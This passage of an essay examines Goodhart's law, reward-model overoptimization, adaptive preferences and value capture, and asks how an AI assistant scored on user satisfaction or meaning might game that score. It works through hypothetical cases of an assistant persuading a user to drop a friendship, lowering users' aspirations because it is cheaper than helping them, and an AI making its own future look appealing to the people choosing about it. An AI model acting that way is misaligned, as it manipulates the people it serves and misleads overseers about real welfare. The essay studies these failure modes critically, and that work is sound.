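Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure and a goal tend to go together, but changing the measure does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that informative answers tend to be long, so a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better. Smiles and happiness also tend to go together, but a system could make people smile more without making them happier.

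In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the measure on purpose. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) retells the story of a governor of Delhi who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. The paper adds that measures based on human approval are particularly open to deception.

Armstrong's evil designer is a case of adversarial Goodhart. A marketing world that nobody designed would be a case of regressional or extremal Goodhart. The difference matters because regressional Goodhart alone makes the winning world worse than it looked, but doesn't make it bad.

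### When a better-looking world is still a better world

Suppose a world's score is its welfare plus its appeal, where appeal is whatever impresses an inspector without making anyone better off. Across worlds, the two are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Welfare has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 3, so appeal accounts for 90% of the variance in the score.

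The variance of the score is 1² + 3² = 10, and welfare supplies one tenth of it. On average, then, welfare also supplies one tenth of any given score:

E[welfare | score = *s*] = *s*/10

The highest-scoring of 1,000 random worlds scores about 10.2 and has an expected welfare of about 1.0. With a million worlds, the top score is about 15.4 and the expected welfare about 1.5. Anyone who could measure welfare directly would reach about 3.2 with a thousand worlds and 4.9 with a million. But even when worlds are chosen by score, expected welfare rises as the search widens, although appeal rises much faster. Someone who had only this poor score should therefore always choose the top-scoring world, so imperfect measurement by itself doesn't support Armstrong's conclusion.

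The result depends on how often appeal takes extreme values. In a normal distribution, extreme values are so rare that a world with a very high score usually has some welfare as well as a lot of appeal. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth. When two heavy-tailed quantities have an enormous sum, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. The top-scoring world would then have extreme appeal and ordinary welfare.

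Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this. They model a score as true value plus an independent error, and ask what happens to expected true value as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of true value, expected true value eventually falls back to the average for unselected worlds.

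El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach similar results. Their rough rule for heavy-tailed errors is that selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates is risky even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

How good the average world is depends on the candidates. It is tolerable if they are all slightly different versions of present society, but it presumably has no people in it if they are all the possible arrangements of a universe. A search can do worse than picking at random only if its errors are related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest-tailed errors, and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection tightens. Siren worlds would fit that description if the worst worlds were also the ones that could look best.

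It is hard to know whether real measures have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, networks that score a chatbot's replies during training, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about those models but is little evidence about more powerful optimisers. Kwa and colleagues also expect that the errors and the true value are not independent in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that does not assume independence.

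Systems that change the people they serve may be especially prone to such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends 100 items in a row to one user, where each item is a number. The user has an underlying taste, but it drifts towards whatever she has already seen. After each item she says whether she would have liked a higher or a lower number, and the program adjusts. Its developers choose the size of the adjustments by testing 100,000 settings on a model of the user, but they underestimate how quickly her taste drifts.

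Across all the settings, the test results had a correlation of 0.8 with the true results. Yet the setting that did best in the test, with 61,099 points, earned only 986 with the user as she really was. The best available setting would have earned 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that such a simple model is compelling evidence about real systems. The true score in their simulation measures how well each item matches the user's taste *after* it has drifted. The program fails because its developers misjudged how fast her tastes would drift, and the simulation cannot count the drift itself as a loss.

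### When appeal uses up what welfare needs

Armstrong's argument doesn't need heavy tails if appeal and welfare compete for the same resources. Suppose each world has 10 units to spend. A unit spent on welfare adds 1 to the score, and a unit spent on appeal adds 3. If a world spends *w* units on welfare and the rest on appeal, then:

score = *w* + 3(10 − *w*) = 30 − 2*w*

The maximiser spends its whole budget on appeal and reaches a score of 30 with a welfare of 0. If every split of the budget is equally likely, a random choice among the worlds that score at least 10 has an average welfare of 5. A more thorough search finds a worse world because each unit spent on welfare instead of appeal lowers the score by 2. The example involves no luck or noise.

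A reader of Armstrong's post doubted that the things we value compete in this way. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will get one that is also aerodynamic, because a car can't be fast and efficient otherwise. Similarly, a society with freedom, good education and a fair distribution of wealth will probably have little crime. The reader thought that achieving all the listed goods while ruining the unlisted ones would take extra work.

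Armstrong answered that even when many worlds have a lot of two good things, the world with the most of one can have none of the other. For example, an AI trying to minimise abortions might create a world where nobody conceives or where there are no people. In a marketing world, the AI would also remove real liberty wherever that made the appearance of liberty more convincing.

They disagree about how easy it is to improve welfare compared with appeal. If we reverse the numbers, so that welfare adds 3 per unit and appeal adds 1, the maximiser puts everything into welfare and people get the best world available. In that case, being happy really is easier than pretending. The reader's argument is convincing for goods that physically depend on each other, like health and clean water, but less convincing for appearances, which a system can often produce directly, as the assistant could in the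 quarrel between friends.

On this view, extra tests look more useful than Armstrong suggests. A visit in person does some good if it makes a good world much harder to fake but only slightly harder to create. How hard each is also depends on what the system can do. The easiest way for a weak system to get smiles is to please people, but a stronger one may find it easier to get them without pleasing anyone, so a test that worked on the first may fail on the second.

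### Settling for good enough

Armstrong suggests that people optimise less when choosing between futures. One way is satisficing, which means accepting something that meets a set standard without looking for the best. He proposes choosing at random among all the worlds that people would judge to be really good. Siren and marketing worlds have to meet very specific conditions, so ordinary acceptable worlds should far outnumber them in that group.

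Satisficing works in the budget example, but less well as the standard rises. A minimum score of 10 gives an average welfare of 5, a minimum of 20 gives 2.5, and a minimum of 28 gives 0.5. In the example with normal distributions, raising the standard always helps. A person who doesn't know which example is closer to her situation can't tell whether to raise or lower her standard. With heavy-tailed errors, a satisficer with a high standard does no better than a maximiser. Kwa and colleagues note that their result about rising thresholds could describe an agent that chooses at random among acceptable actions.

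Another way to optimise less is to search fewer worlds. The best of a thousand random worlds is very unlikely to be a marketing world, but also very unlikely to be good, and Armstrong guesses that finding good ones would take a search of at least a trillion. Suppose one world in a trillion is acceptable and one in 10¹⁸ is a marketing world. A search of 10¹⁴ worlds would then find about a hundred acceptable ones and have about a one in ten thousand chance of including a marketing world. A search of 10²⁰ would include about a hundred marketing worlds and would pick one of them. Rarity therefore protects people who search moderately, but nobody knows the real proportions, and rarity gives no protection against a system that designs worlds to meet the selection criteria.

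Armstrong also suggests considering only realistic futures. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as which charities to support or which AIs to switch on, lead to about 33 million possible worlds. That is few enough that a marketing world is unlikely to appear by accident, and because the decisions matter, some of these worlds should be good. He adds the condition that none of the AIs is optimising for the inspectors' approval.

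That condition is harder to meet than it sounds. One commenter imagined one of the decisions being whether to buy shares in a small AI company. Several years later, the company builds an AI that has harmful goals and would not exist without the company's funders. Such an AI has a reason to make the future in which it exists look attractive to the people now deciding whether to buy.

Another commenter pointed out that satisficing assumes bad worlds that look good are rare. An AI whose designers got its goals almost right might create a world that looks excellent but is terrible. Since it is easier to get the goals almost right than exactly right, there may be more of these worlds than good ones. An AI choosing at random among worlds that look good enough would then often pick a terrible one.

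Another difficulty is that real systems don't choose at random. A system that is told to reach a score of at least 10, and that also tries to save resources, would look for the way that uses the fewest resources. In the budget example, that means putting three and a third units into appeal and none into welfare.

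## Adaptive preferences and whether satisfying them benefits anyone

A system can get a good score without making anyone better off by producing appeal or by getting people to ask for less. People often come to ask for less without any machine involved. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when it has shifted to fit what the person can get. They have mostly discussed such preferences in connection with poverty and the position of women, asking whether someone who is content in bad circumstances is well off. The same question arises for the woman whose assistant talked her out of friendship.

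### The fox and the grapes

The standard account of adaptive preferences is *Sour Grapes*, by the social theorist Jon Elster (1983). In the fable behind the title, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes, declares that they are sour, and stops wanting them. If welfare is getting what you want, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But as Elster points out in the title chapter, the fox thinks they are sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. That makes it hard to justify keeping the grapes from him by citing his opinion of them.

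Elster raises two objections to utilitarians who aim to satisfy people's desires. If people could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so their desires would be no guide to choosing between policies. He also thinks the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well it copes without them. This second objection is an intuition that a Stoic might not share.

In a preface to the book, the philosopher Richard Holton notes that the fable isn't quite accurate, because the fox makes a factual mistake. A purer example would be a fox who knows the grapes are sweet and no longer wants them. In the earlier notation, the fox in the fable changes his beliefs (*b*), while Holton's fox changes his standards (*v*).

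The woman who quarrelled with her friend could give up on the friendship in several ways, most of which don't fit Elster's description. She might spend a year mostly alone and find that she likes quiet evenings more than she expected. Her preference would then have changed because she learned what solitude is like, and it might have changed even if the friend had wanted to come back.

Or she might still miss her friend but stop trying to do anything about it. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, calls this resignation and describes two ways people come to stop acting on a desire they still have. Some learn from repeated failure that nothing they do helps. Others learn from insults or moral teaching that their wishes don't count.

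She might also decide that missing her friend is making her miserable, put away the photographs, and train herself to enjoy other company. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. He defines an adaptive preference as one where her desire fades because the friend is out of reach, without her deciding that it should or noticing why. He adds that this process tends to overshoot, so she may come to despise her friend when she only needed to stop missing her.

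Character planning and adaptation are hard to tell apart, because in both a person's wants change to fit her options. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tests several ways of distinguishing them. The difference can't just be whether a desire was formed consciously, since people don't consciously decide to become hungry or sleepy, and nobody thinks those desires are suspect. Another suggestion is that meta-preferences guide character planning while blind drives produce adaptation. But the philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman who was brought up to want to be obedient, and who therefore disapproves of her own wish not to wash the dishes. That wish seems more her own than her meta-preference for obedience.

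Colburn answers that adaptation relies on covert influence, meaning that the person can't be aware of what really explains the preference while that influence is working. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this doesn't show anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Most people couldn't say where many of their tastes came from, so covert influence alone seems a weak reason to discount a preference.

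### Contentment in bad circumstances

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum brought adaptive preferences into debates about development. Both defend the capability approach, which judges how people are doing by what they are able to do and be. One of their reasons is that deprived people often adjust to their situation and then, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant. A government that relied on such reports could conclude that the most deprived people need the least help.

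Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concludes that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. One of her examples is Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but that women had to put up with it. She didn't think of it as a violation of her rights. Nussbaum holds that a preference for putting up with abuse, if it is a preference at all, should not have the same role in policy as a preference for protecting one's body.

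Breakey replies that Vasanti's preferences never adapted, because she hated the abuse even though she had resigned herself to it. If so, her situation is already bad for her under a theory that counts desires, since she still wanted the abuse to stop. She did not believe that her desires mattered, and reformers can change a belief with evidence and argument. Breakey thinks most of Sen's and Nussbaum's examples are like this.

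This is convincing about Vasanti but probably not about everyone. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (Nussbaum, 2012), the book version of her argument, opens with a woman's account of the unsanitary quarters she and other women lived in. A doctor had assumed the conditions caused them constant pain. The woman says he was mistaken, because neglect doesn't seem unjust to people with low self-regard and so doesn't hurt them. Breakey's resigned person is unhappy, so a careful interviewer could discover that something is wrong, but this woman has no hidden pain to discover.

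People also apply the idea to much milder cases. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009) uses it to examine the choices of young people in a research project who had rejected higher education. A school leaver who says that university isn't for him may have adapted to poor prospects or may simply know what he likes, and we can't tell which from his statement alone.

### Reasons to respect adaptive preferences

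Some adaptation is good for people. Breakey notes that Nussbaum herself mentions children who wish they could fly and grow up to accept that they can't. He draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, who thought it unwise to keep desires that one is unlikely to fulfil. Such desires lead to disappointment, and to fear and stress while the outcome is uncertain. Wanting something can be uncomfortable in itself, and pursuing the impossible takes time and effort from other things. The Stoics added that if a person wants only what is in her own power, nobody can control her by giving or withholding what she wants.

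That last benefit depends on who changes the woman's preference. If she trains herself to stop needing her friend, she becomes less dependent on other people. But if an assistant has to keep persuading her that she doesn't need her friend, she may end up depending on the assistant.

Bruckner proposed a test for whether an adaptive preference is rational. As Breakey reports it, the preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, regardless of how she acquired it. Breakey illustrates this with a woman called Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game and would feel its loss deeply. Her parents treated her badly, but discounting her love of tennis for that reason would harm her further.

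A preference can fail the test when someone adapts on the basis of a mistake. Breakey uses the Stoic Epictetus's example of girls whom men value only for giving pleasure, and who come to put all their hopes in their looks. They don't realise that they could be happy in other ways or that this happiness won't last, and with better information they might not endorse what they want. The test gives less protection against the assistant. If it has thoroughly changed the woman's values, it has also changed the standards she would use to reflect on them. Whether those standards are still her own is a question about how they arose, which needs separate treatment.

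Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), worries about how outsiders use the concept. Many choices that seem to show a damaged will are sensible bargains. A woman who defers to her husband's family may do so because they control the house and her access to her children, and she may know exactly what she is giving up. She prefers deference to destitution, but that doesn't mean she would prefer it to independence. If development workers treat her as unable to judge her own interests, they insult her and may take away the best option she has. Khader therefore criticises as adaptive only those preferences that are inconsistent with a basic level of flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that we would expect them to give up in better ones. She thinks outsiders should talk to the people concerned to find out whether a preference fits this description.

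Terlazzo (2016), in *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully*, tries to keep the concept without insulting the people it describes by setting a standard for the options open to a person. On this view, poor options are an injustice whatever she prefers, so a reformer can improve them without telling her that she wants the wrong things. The standard helps less when a person has good options but has lost interest in them, like the woman in the altered-tastes case.

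Khader and Breakey both allow that adaptive preferences can be criticised. Breakey distinguishes what a preference can justify for the person who has it from what it can justify for others. A woman under an illiberal regime may reasonably decide she doesn't want a career, and others should respect that decision when they deal with her. But her decision doesn't justify closing careers to her daughters, who may grow up in a different situation. The distinction matters for any system that learns from what people report. One person's adaptation may be sensible for her, but if a developer treats it as evidence of what people in general want, the system will offer others less than they could have had.

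### Whether a new desire is worth satisfying

Debates about adaptive preferences concern desires that shrink when circumstances are bad. A system that shapes preferences could also give people desires that it can satisfy. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* defines a preference as satisfied if what the person prefers is the case, so it doesn't matter where the preference came from. If each satisfied preference adds to a person's welfare, giving her a new preference and satisfying it makes her better off.

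Parfit's addict, who craves a drug every day and always gets it, is the standard counterexample to the view that wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires minus frustrated ones. He regrets his addiction, but Parfit supposes that his frustrated wish to be cured is weaker than the craving. If each day's satisfied craving counts for 5 and the frustrated wish counts for minus 1, this view implies that the addict is 4 better off every day, and that a stronger drug would make him better off still.

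One way to avoid this result is to count only preferences about one's life as a whole, which Parfit calls global preferences. The addict would rather have a life without the addiction, so on this view the injections make him worse off. But this works only because he still has that preference, and someone could change it too.

In a 2006 paper, the philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would change what he wants. He is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would instantly replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is assured that it would bring him more satisfaction over his lifetime. We can add that he would afterwards prefer his new life as a whole, which rules out Parfit's solution. Nobody deceives him, so the objection to the experience machine doesn't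 apply.

People dislike the pill partly because the new tastes are of low quality. We can remove that objection by supposing that the pill instead gives him an insatiable appetite for reading science. He would learn a great deal, live on his savings, and never think about Sam again. Many people will still feel that he shouldn't take it, even if they have nothing against science. An objective list theorist could point to the loss of love and friendship, but might have to approve the pill if it also supplied a new wife and friends. The remaining objection is that he would lose the particular people and projects he loves now.

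John Rawls raised this worry in a 1982 essay. A person who cared only about overall satisfaction would be ready to take up any new convictions, and to drop any attachment or loyalty, whenever that promised more of it. Rawls calls such people "bare persons". Their spouses and causes are replaceable, and it is doubtful whether someone who would leave a spouse for greater satisfaction loves that spouse at all.

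A defender of the pill can answer that some people would accept the description. Someone who has loved a person for ten years without being loved back might gladly take a pill to end it, and many people would like to lose their anxieties. For them the change satisfies a desire they already have. This answer doesn't cover people who would refuse the pill. If Arneson cares more about Sam than about his own satisfaction, counting all satisfied desires still implies that taking the pill would be better for him, and that giving it to him secretly would benefit him. Applied to whole populations, the same reasoning would favour replacing people with creatures that are easier to satisfy.

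Dale Dorsey's 2019 example is closer to the assistant's choice. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut, and she would pass the final test if she took it. She could instead take a pill that makes her prefer to stay an ordinary pilot. Either way she gets what she wants, and the pill is less trouble. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to become an astronaut. If so, satisfying her desire and replacing it with one already satisfied are not equally good for her, even if she ends up equally satisfied.

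### Views on which new desires don't count

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On a preference-affecting view, which applies the same idea to preferences, it is good to satisfy the preferences people have, but the fact that a new preference would be satisfied is no reason to create it.

Suppose Arneson's life without the pill would contain 70 units of satisfied desire, all from his present loves. With the pill, he would get nothing from those and 100 units from his new tastes. If we count every satisfied desire, he should take the pill, by 100 to 70. But if we count only the desires he has before choosing, he should refuse it, by 70 to 0, however much satisfaction his new tastes would bring.

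People are sometimes wrong about their own good, but Arneson would not be neglecting his future desires by refusing the pill. A young man who doesn't save for old age is neglecting his, because he will want money at seventy whatever he does now. Arneson will want television and sermons only if he takes the pill, so refusing it would leave no later desire for them unsatisfied.

A more cautious critic might say that the pill would benefit Arneson but that giving it to him against his will would be wrong. This position protects him from being drugged, but it is odd to forbid people to do him a favour because he doesn't want it. It also gives a bystander little reason to warn him if he is about to take the pill by accident. Others hold that we can't compare two lives built on such different desires. If so, as Arneson says, we should be neither glad nor sad for a friend who has swallowed the pill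 by mistake. Most friends would be sad, and a preference-affecting view explains why.

The view has its own difficulties, starting with which desires to count. If we count only present desires, we ignore changes that will happen anyway, such as a teenager's growing interest in having a career. If we count the desires a person would have if we did nothing, we get the wrong answer about the accident, because Arneson would swallow the pill and, with his new desires, approve of having done so. If we judge each outcome by the desires that exist in it, we may approve of whatever happens. A defender of the view needs a version that avoids all three results.

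Raising children is a harder test for the view that new desires don't count. Parents spend years giving a child desires she didn't have, by teaching her to read, taking her swimming and playing her music. Most people think this is good for her, but it is not obvious why it would be if that view is right.

Part of the answer is that the child will want to enjoy herself and have friends whatever her parents do, and swimming helps her satisfy those desires. Another part is that she may be disposed to like music before she has heard any, in which case her parents are discovering a preference more than creating one. These explanations cover most ordinary interests, including those that adults acquire, such as a love of poetry.

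But an appeal to dispositions can justify too much. The woman in the quarrel may always have been disposed to enjoy solitude, and the assistant could claim to have discovered that. The defender can tell the cases apart by looking at what happened to each person's existing desires. Swimming lessons leave a child's love for her parents and her toys largely unchanged, and a new taste for quiet evenings could leave a friendship intact. The assistant, however, got its result by removing a desire the woman already had.

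That explains well what is wrong with the assistant, but growing up also removes desires. Many fourteen-year-olds no longer care about some of the things they cared about at seven, and few parents would want to prevent that. A hybrid view allows for this by giving new desires less weight than existing ones. If new desires count for half, Arneson's 100 units are worth 50 and he should refuse the pill, but he should take it if it offers more than 140. On this view, a large enough gain can justify giving up Sam, and somebody has to choose how much weight new desires get.

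Another possible explanation is that such a pill would replace Arneson with someone else, so the gain wouldn't go to him. That is plausible if the pill changes everything he cares about, but losing a single friendship, or interest in it, doesn't make anyone a different person. The explanation is therefore weakest for small changes, which are the easiest for a system to bring about.

### When lowering aspirations is cheaper

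Premise 4 said that changing a person's standards is sometimes cheaper than improving her circumstances. A formula from the psychologist William James makes the condition more exact. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he defined self-esteem as a person's success divided by her pretensions, and remarked that she can raise the fraction by reducing the bottom as well as by increasing the top. The same fraction gives a simple model of satisfaction:

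satisfaction = attainment / aspiration

If we measure attainment and aspiration on the same scale, a satisfaction of 1 means a person has everything she aspires to. Suppose the woman in the quarrel has an attainment of 6 and an aspiration of 10, so her satisfaction is 6/10, or 0.60. Raising her attainment by one unit increases her satisfaction to 7/10, a gain of 0.10, while lowering her aspiration by one unit increases it to 6/9, a gain of about 0.07. As long as she has less than she wants, a unit of real improvement raises her satisfaction more than a unit of lowered aspiration.

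For small changes, a unit of attainment adds 1/aspiration, and a unit less of aspiration adds attainment/aspiration². Dividing one by the other gives:

aspiration / attainment = 10/6 ≈ 1.7

So lowering her aspirations is the more efficient option for the system only if a unit of improvement takes more than about 1.7 times as much time or computing power as a unit of lowered aspirations. This comparison doesn't count what the woman loses by giving up her friend.

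When the assistant aims for a higher satisfaction score, persuading her to lower her aspirations needs less of an advantage over raising her attainment. To bring her satisfaction back to 0.80, the assistant could add 2 units of attainment (8/10) or remove 2.5 units of aspiration (6/7.5). If each unit of attainment takes ten conversations, persuasion takes fewer conversations overall when each unit of lowered aspiration takes fewer than eight. Reaching a full score of 1 takes 4 units either way, so persuasion needs only to take fewer than ten conversations per unit. Rewarding only perfect scores therefore favours persuasion more than rewarding modest improvements does.

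Aspirations that rise with success also favour persuasion. Suppose that each unit of attainment leads the woman to want half a unit more. One unit of improvement then takes her to 7/10.5, or about 0.67, the same as if she wanted one unit less. If rising aspirations explain the Easterlin paradox, a system that tries to help honestly will make slow progress.

The figure of 1.7 follows from the choice of a fraction, and no one has measured it. If dissatisfaction were just the gap between aspiration and attainment, lowering aspiration by one unit would reduce it as much as raising attainment by one unit, and persuasion would be the better option whenever it took even slightly fewer resources.

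In this model, adaptation can also hide need. Someone with an attainment of 2 and an aspiration of 10 has a satisfaction of only 0.20. Lowering her aspirations would be the better option only if it took less than a fifth of the resources per unit that raising her attainment did, so a system serving her has a strong reason to improve her life. But if she has already adapted and aspires to only 2.5, her satisfaction is 0.80, higher than the 0.60 of the woman with an attainment of 6. Raising her attainment by half a unit would satisfy her completely. The system would then have no reason, based on her score, to do anything else for her, although she would still have less than half of what the other woman has.

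## When a measure of meaning replaces what people find meaningful

A developer who is worried about lowered aspirations might score the assistant on how meaningful its user's life is, rather than on how satisfied she is. A person who wants very little may be satisfied with very little, but she may not find much meaning in it, so lowering her aspirations looks less likely to raise this score. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call for AI systems that support human flourishing, which they take to include meaning and purpose as well as health, character and close relationships. They warn against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise. But anyone who trains a system to support meaning still needs to tell whether it is succeeding, and the easiest way is to ask the user.

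### What a questionnaire records

Felt meaning is a person's own feeling that her life makes sense, matters and has a purpose. *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire* (Steger, Frazier and colleagues, 2006) measures it with ten statements that people rate from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). Five, such as "I understand my life's meaning" and "My life has a clear sense of purpose", cover the presence of meaning. The other five, such as "I am looking for something that makes my life feel meaningful", cover the search for it.

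Older questionnaires built in their designers' values. One treated excitement and responsibility as part of meaning, so people who cared about neither scored low. Some also asked about suicidal thoughts or feeling good, which made it hard to separate meaning from mood. Steger and colleagues therefore let respondents use their own criteria, and they acknowledge that this leaves unclear what people consider when they judge their lives.

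The presence statements favour clarity, since four of the five in effect test whether the respondent knows what her purpose or meaning is. A doctor who is torn between her patients and her children may have plenty to live for and still score lower than someone with one simple goal. If the developer also rewarded low search scores, the assistant would be rewarded whenever a user stopped asking whether she was living as she should.

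### Wolf's account

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), the philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a life has meaning when a person is actively and lovingly engaged in projects of objective worth. This hybrid account requires both an attitude and something that deserves it. A surgeon who saves lives but is bored by every operation lacks the attitude. Wolf's own example of someone with only the attitude is a woman whose whole life revolves around her pet goldfish.

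Wolf also discusses the philosopher Richard Taylor's version of the story of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to roll a stone up a hill for ever. In this version, the gods take pity on him and inject him with a substance that makes him love rolling stones. Taylor thought meaning comes from within, so a Sisyphus who loves his task has what he needs for a meaningful life. Wolf thinks the injection fulfils him but doesn't make his life meaningful. He would still get the top score on the questionnaire, as the woman whose assistant changed her tastes would for satisfaction.

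Critics of Wolf ask who decides which projects have worth. She offers no list and claims no special authority for philosophers, which doesn't help a developer who needs a score. If a company wrote the list, it would risk the paternalism that Laukkonen and colleagues warn about, in which a system pushes users towards a limited set of values and presents this as kindness. So a developer is likely to measure only people's attitudes to their projects, not the projects' worth, and training on that score wouldn't reward a system for directing people to better projects.

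### Small changes that move the score

Experiments suggest that very slight influences can change how meaningful life feels. Heintzelman, Trent and King (2013) asked adults to rate photographs of trees. Those who saw the photographs in seasonal order then reported more meaning in life than those who saw them in random order. The same happened when people read groups of three words that shared a hidden link instead of unrelated words. Differences in mood did not explain either result.

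Stillman, Baumeister and colleagues (2009) found in two experiments that people who were rejected rated their lives as less meaningful. In one, people recorded a video introducing themselves, and a stranger who had supposedly watched it refused to meet them. In the other, people played Cyberball, a computer game in which the other players stop throwing them the ball.

Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) analysed 120 Cyberball studies with nearly 12,000 participants and found that exclusion had an average effect of more than 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large. But that figure combines several outcomes, including belonging and self-esteem, and many of the questions concern how people felt during a game lasting a few minutes. It doesn't show that a game can change how people rate their whole lives by the same amount. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) found that exclusion lowered people's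 sense of meaningful existence even when they knew a computer controlled the other players.

None of these experiments shows a lasting change, and nobody came to value trees or ball games. In the earlier notation, they probably changed *S* or *R* and left *v* unchanged. A developer who collected ratings every week could still mistake a series of brief rises in the ratings for a better life. IPPA's *Meaning In Life Scientific Measures* (2024) reports that Costin and Vignoles found that a sense of mattering was a stronger precursor of meaning judgements than purpose or coherence. An assistant that remembers a user's birthday and remarks on her absence could give her that sense, whether or not she matters to any person.

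### How value capture works

A lasting change in what a person cares about needs a different mechanism, such as the one C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, calls value capture. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) begins with a relative of his who went on a long European holiday with two old friends. She had looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. They also cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goals. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

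Value capture starts with a value that is rich, subtle or still taking shape. Nguyen wants to be fit, by which he means something like feeling good in his body, managing difficult movements comfortably, and losing the clumsiness that comes from too much time at a laptop. Then a device or an institution presents a simplified version of that value from outside, usually as a number. The Fitbit measures steps because a mass-produced device can count them, and it presents the count as a score.

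Next, the person adopts the simplified version without adapting it to herself. Nguyen gives several reasons why this is tempting. People tend to believe what is easy to process, as numbers are. A clear goal is also pleasant to pursue, as in a game, where players always know what to do and how well they have done. With a shared number, people also don't have to explain themselves, since a stranger can understand 10,000 steps more easily than why rock climbing makes you happy when running never did.

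Finally, a person bases her decisions mainly on the number, and whatever it leaves out loses its influence. A Fitbit doesn't measure the calm of paddling a canoe across a lake or the company of a team, so someone who chooses her exercise by its readings will tend to give these up.

Many people who judge their health and friendships by a number would still say that they value health and friendship. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the number changes how they apply a value but not how they describe it. An academic may say for his whole career that he cares about understanding, but judge each article by its citation count. A developer who asked users to state their values once a year would miss this kind of capture.

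### Grades and rankings

Grades show why the simplified version usually has to be crude. A teacher who writes comments can give a future nurse different advice from a future journalist. An admissions officer with thousands of applications can't compare such comments, so schools compress them into grades and then average the grades. Nguyen draws on historians and sociologists who find the same pattern elsewhere. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than where the soil was poor. Only local people could say how much land made a hide, so distant administrators preferred acres, which are the same size everywhere because they don't account for what the land can produce.

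Nguyen doesn't think better metrics would solve the problem, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing to everyone, and such numbers can't fit each person's circumstances. The argument is less decisive for AI. A conversational system could in principle keep a different description of a good life for every user, but a company that wants to compare versions of its assistant across millions of users will want to use the same measure for all of them.

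Nguyen's most detailed case is the ranking of American law schools by the magazine *US News and World Report*. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that before the rankings, law schools pursued different missions, such as research, corporate law or helping poor communities nearby, so choosing a school made students think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most students tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them.

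Part of this was a response to incentives. Employers look at rankings too, so a student who only wants a job has a reason to follow them. A dean who loses donations when the school drops five places may change its admissions policy without changing his values. Espeland and Sauder studied online discussions among applicants, which don't clearly show whether a student cares about the ranking or only thinks employers do. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is better evidence because no reward depended on it. The committee behind it warned that it was a gross oversimplification, but the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry reports that governments still became intensely concerned with their positions.

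Nguyen experienced value capture himself. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says he went into philosophy because he loved strange questions about beauty and the meaning of life. In graduate school he learned that philosophers rank their journals and departments, and he became obsessed with moving up and began writing technical papers that bored him. He eventually realised that he had given up better-paid careers for a profession that only made sense if he loved it, and was now doing work he hated.

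### Why it matters if people agree to it

Value capture is often voluntary. People buy a Fitbit because they expect it to make them walk more, so it is hard to say that it violates their autonomy. Nguyen is undecided about whether it does. He rejects the idea that real values must come from within, since people get most of theirs from families, friends and teachers. For example, a friend taught him to love jazz, and over the years he turned what he learned from her into his own taste.

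Nguyen's main objection is that captured values fit people badly. He relies on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who argues that people learn what to value by trying out a goal and noticing how their life goes while they pursue it. Interest and enjoyment suggest that the goal suits them, while boredom suggests that it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual aim of climbing harder routes and was miserable. He then looked for elegant routes that he could climb delicately, and began to come home rested and happy. Someone whose values had been captured by the difficulty scale would not have made that change.

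This argument concerns how well a person's life goes as she experiences it, so even a hedonist can accept it. For the same reason, it has less force against an assistant scored on how purposeful its users feel. If boredom is the sign of a bad fit, a system that reliably prevents boredom may remove only the sign while seeming to fix the problem. Journal rankings could redirect Nguyen's work but not make him enjoy it, which is how he noticed that he was captured. If an assistant had kept him feeling purposeful while he wrote those papers, he would have had less reason to stop.

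### Value collapse

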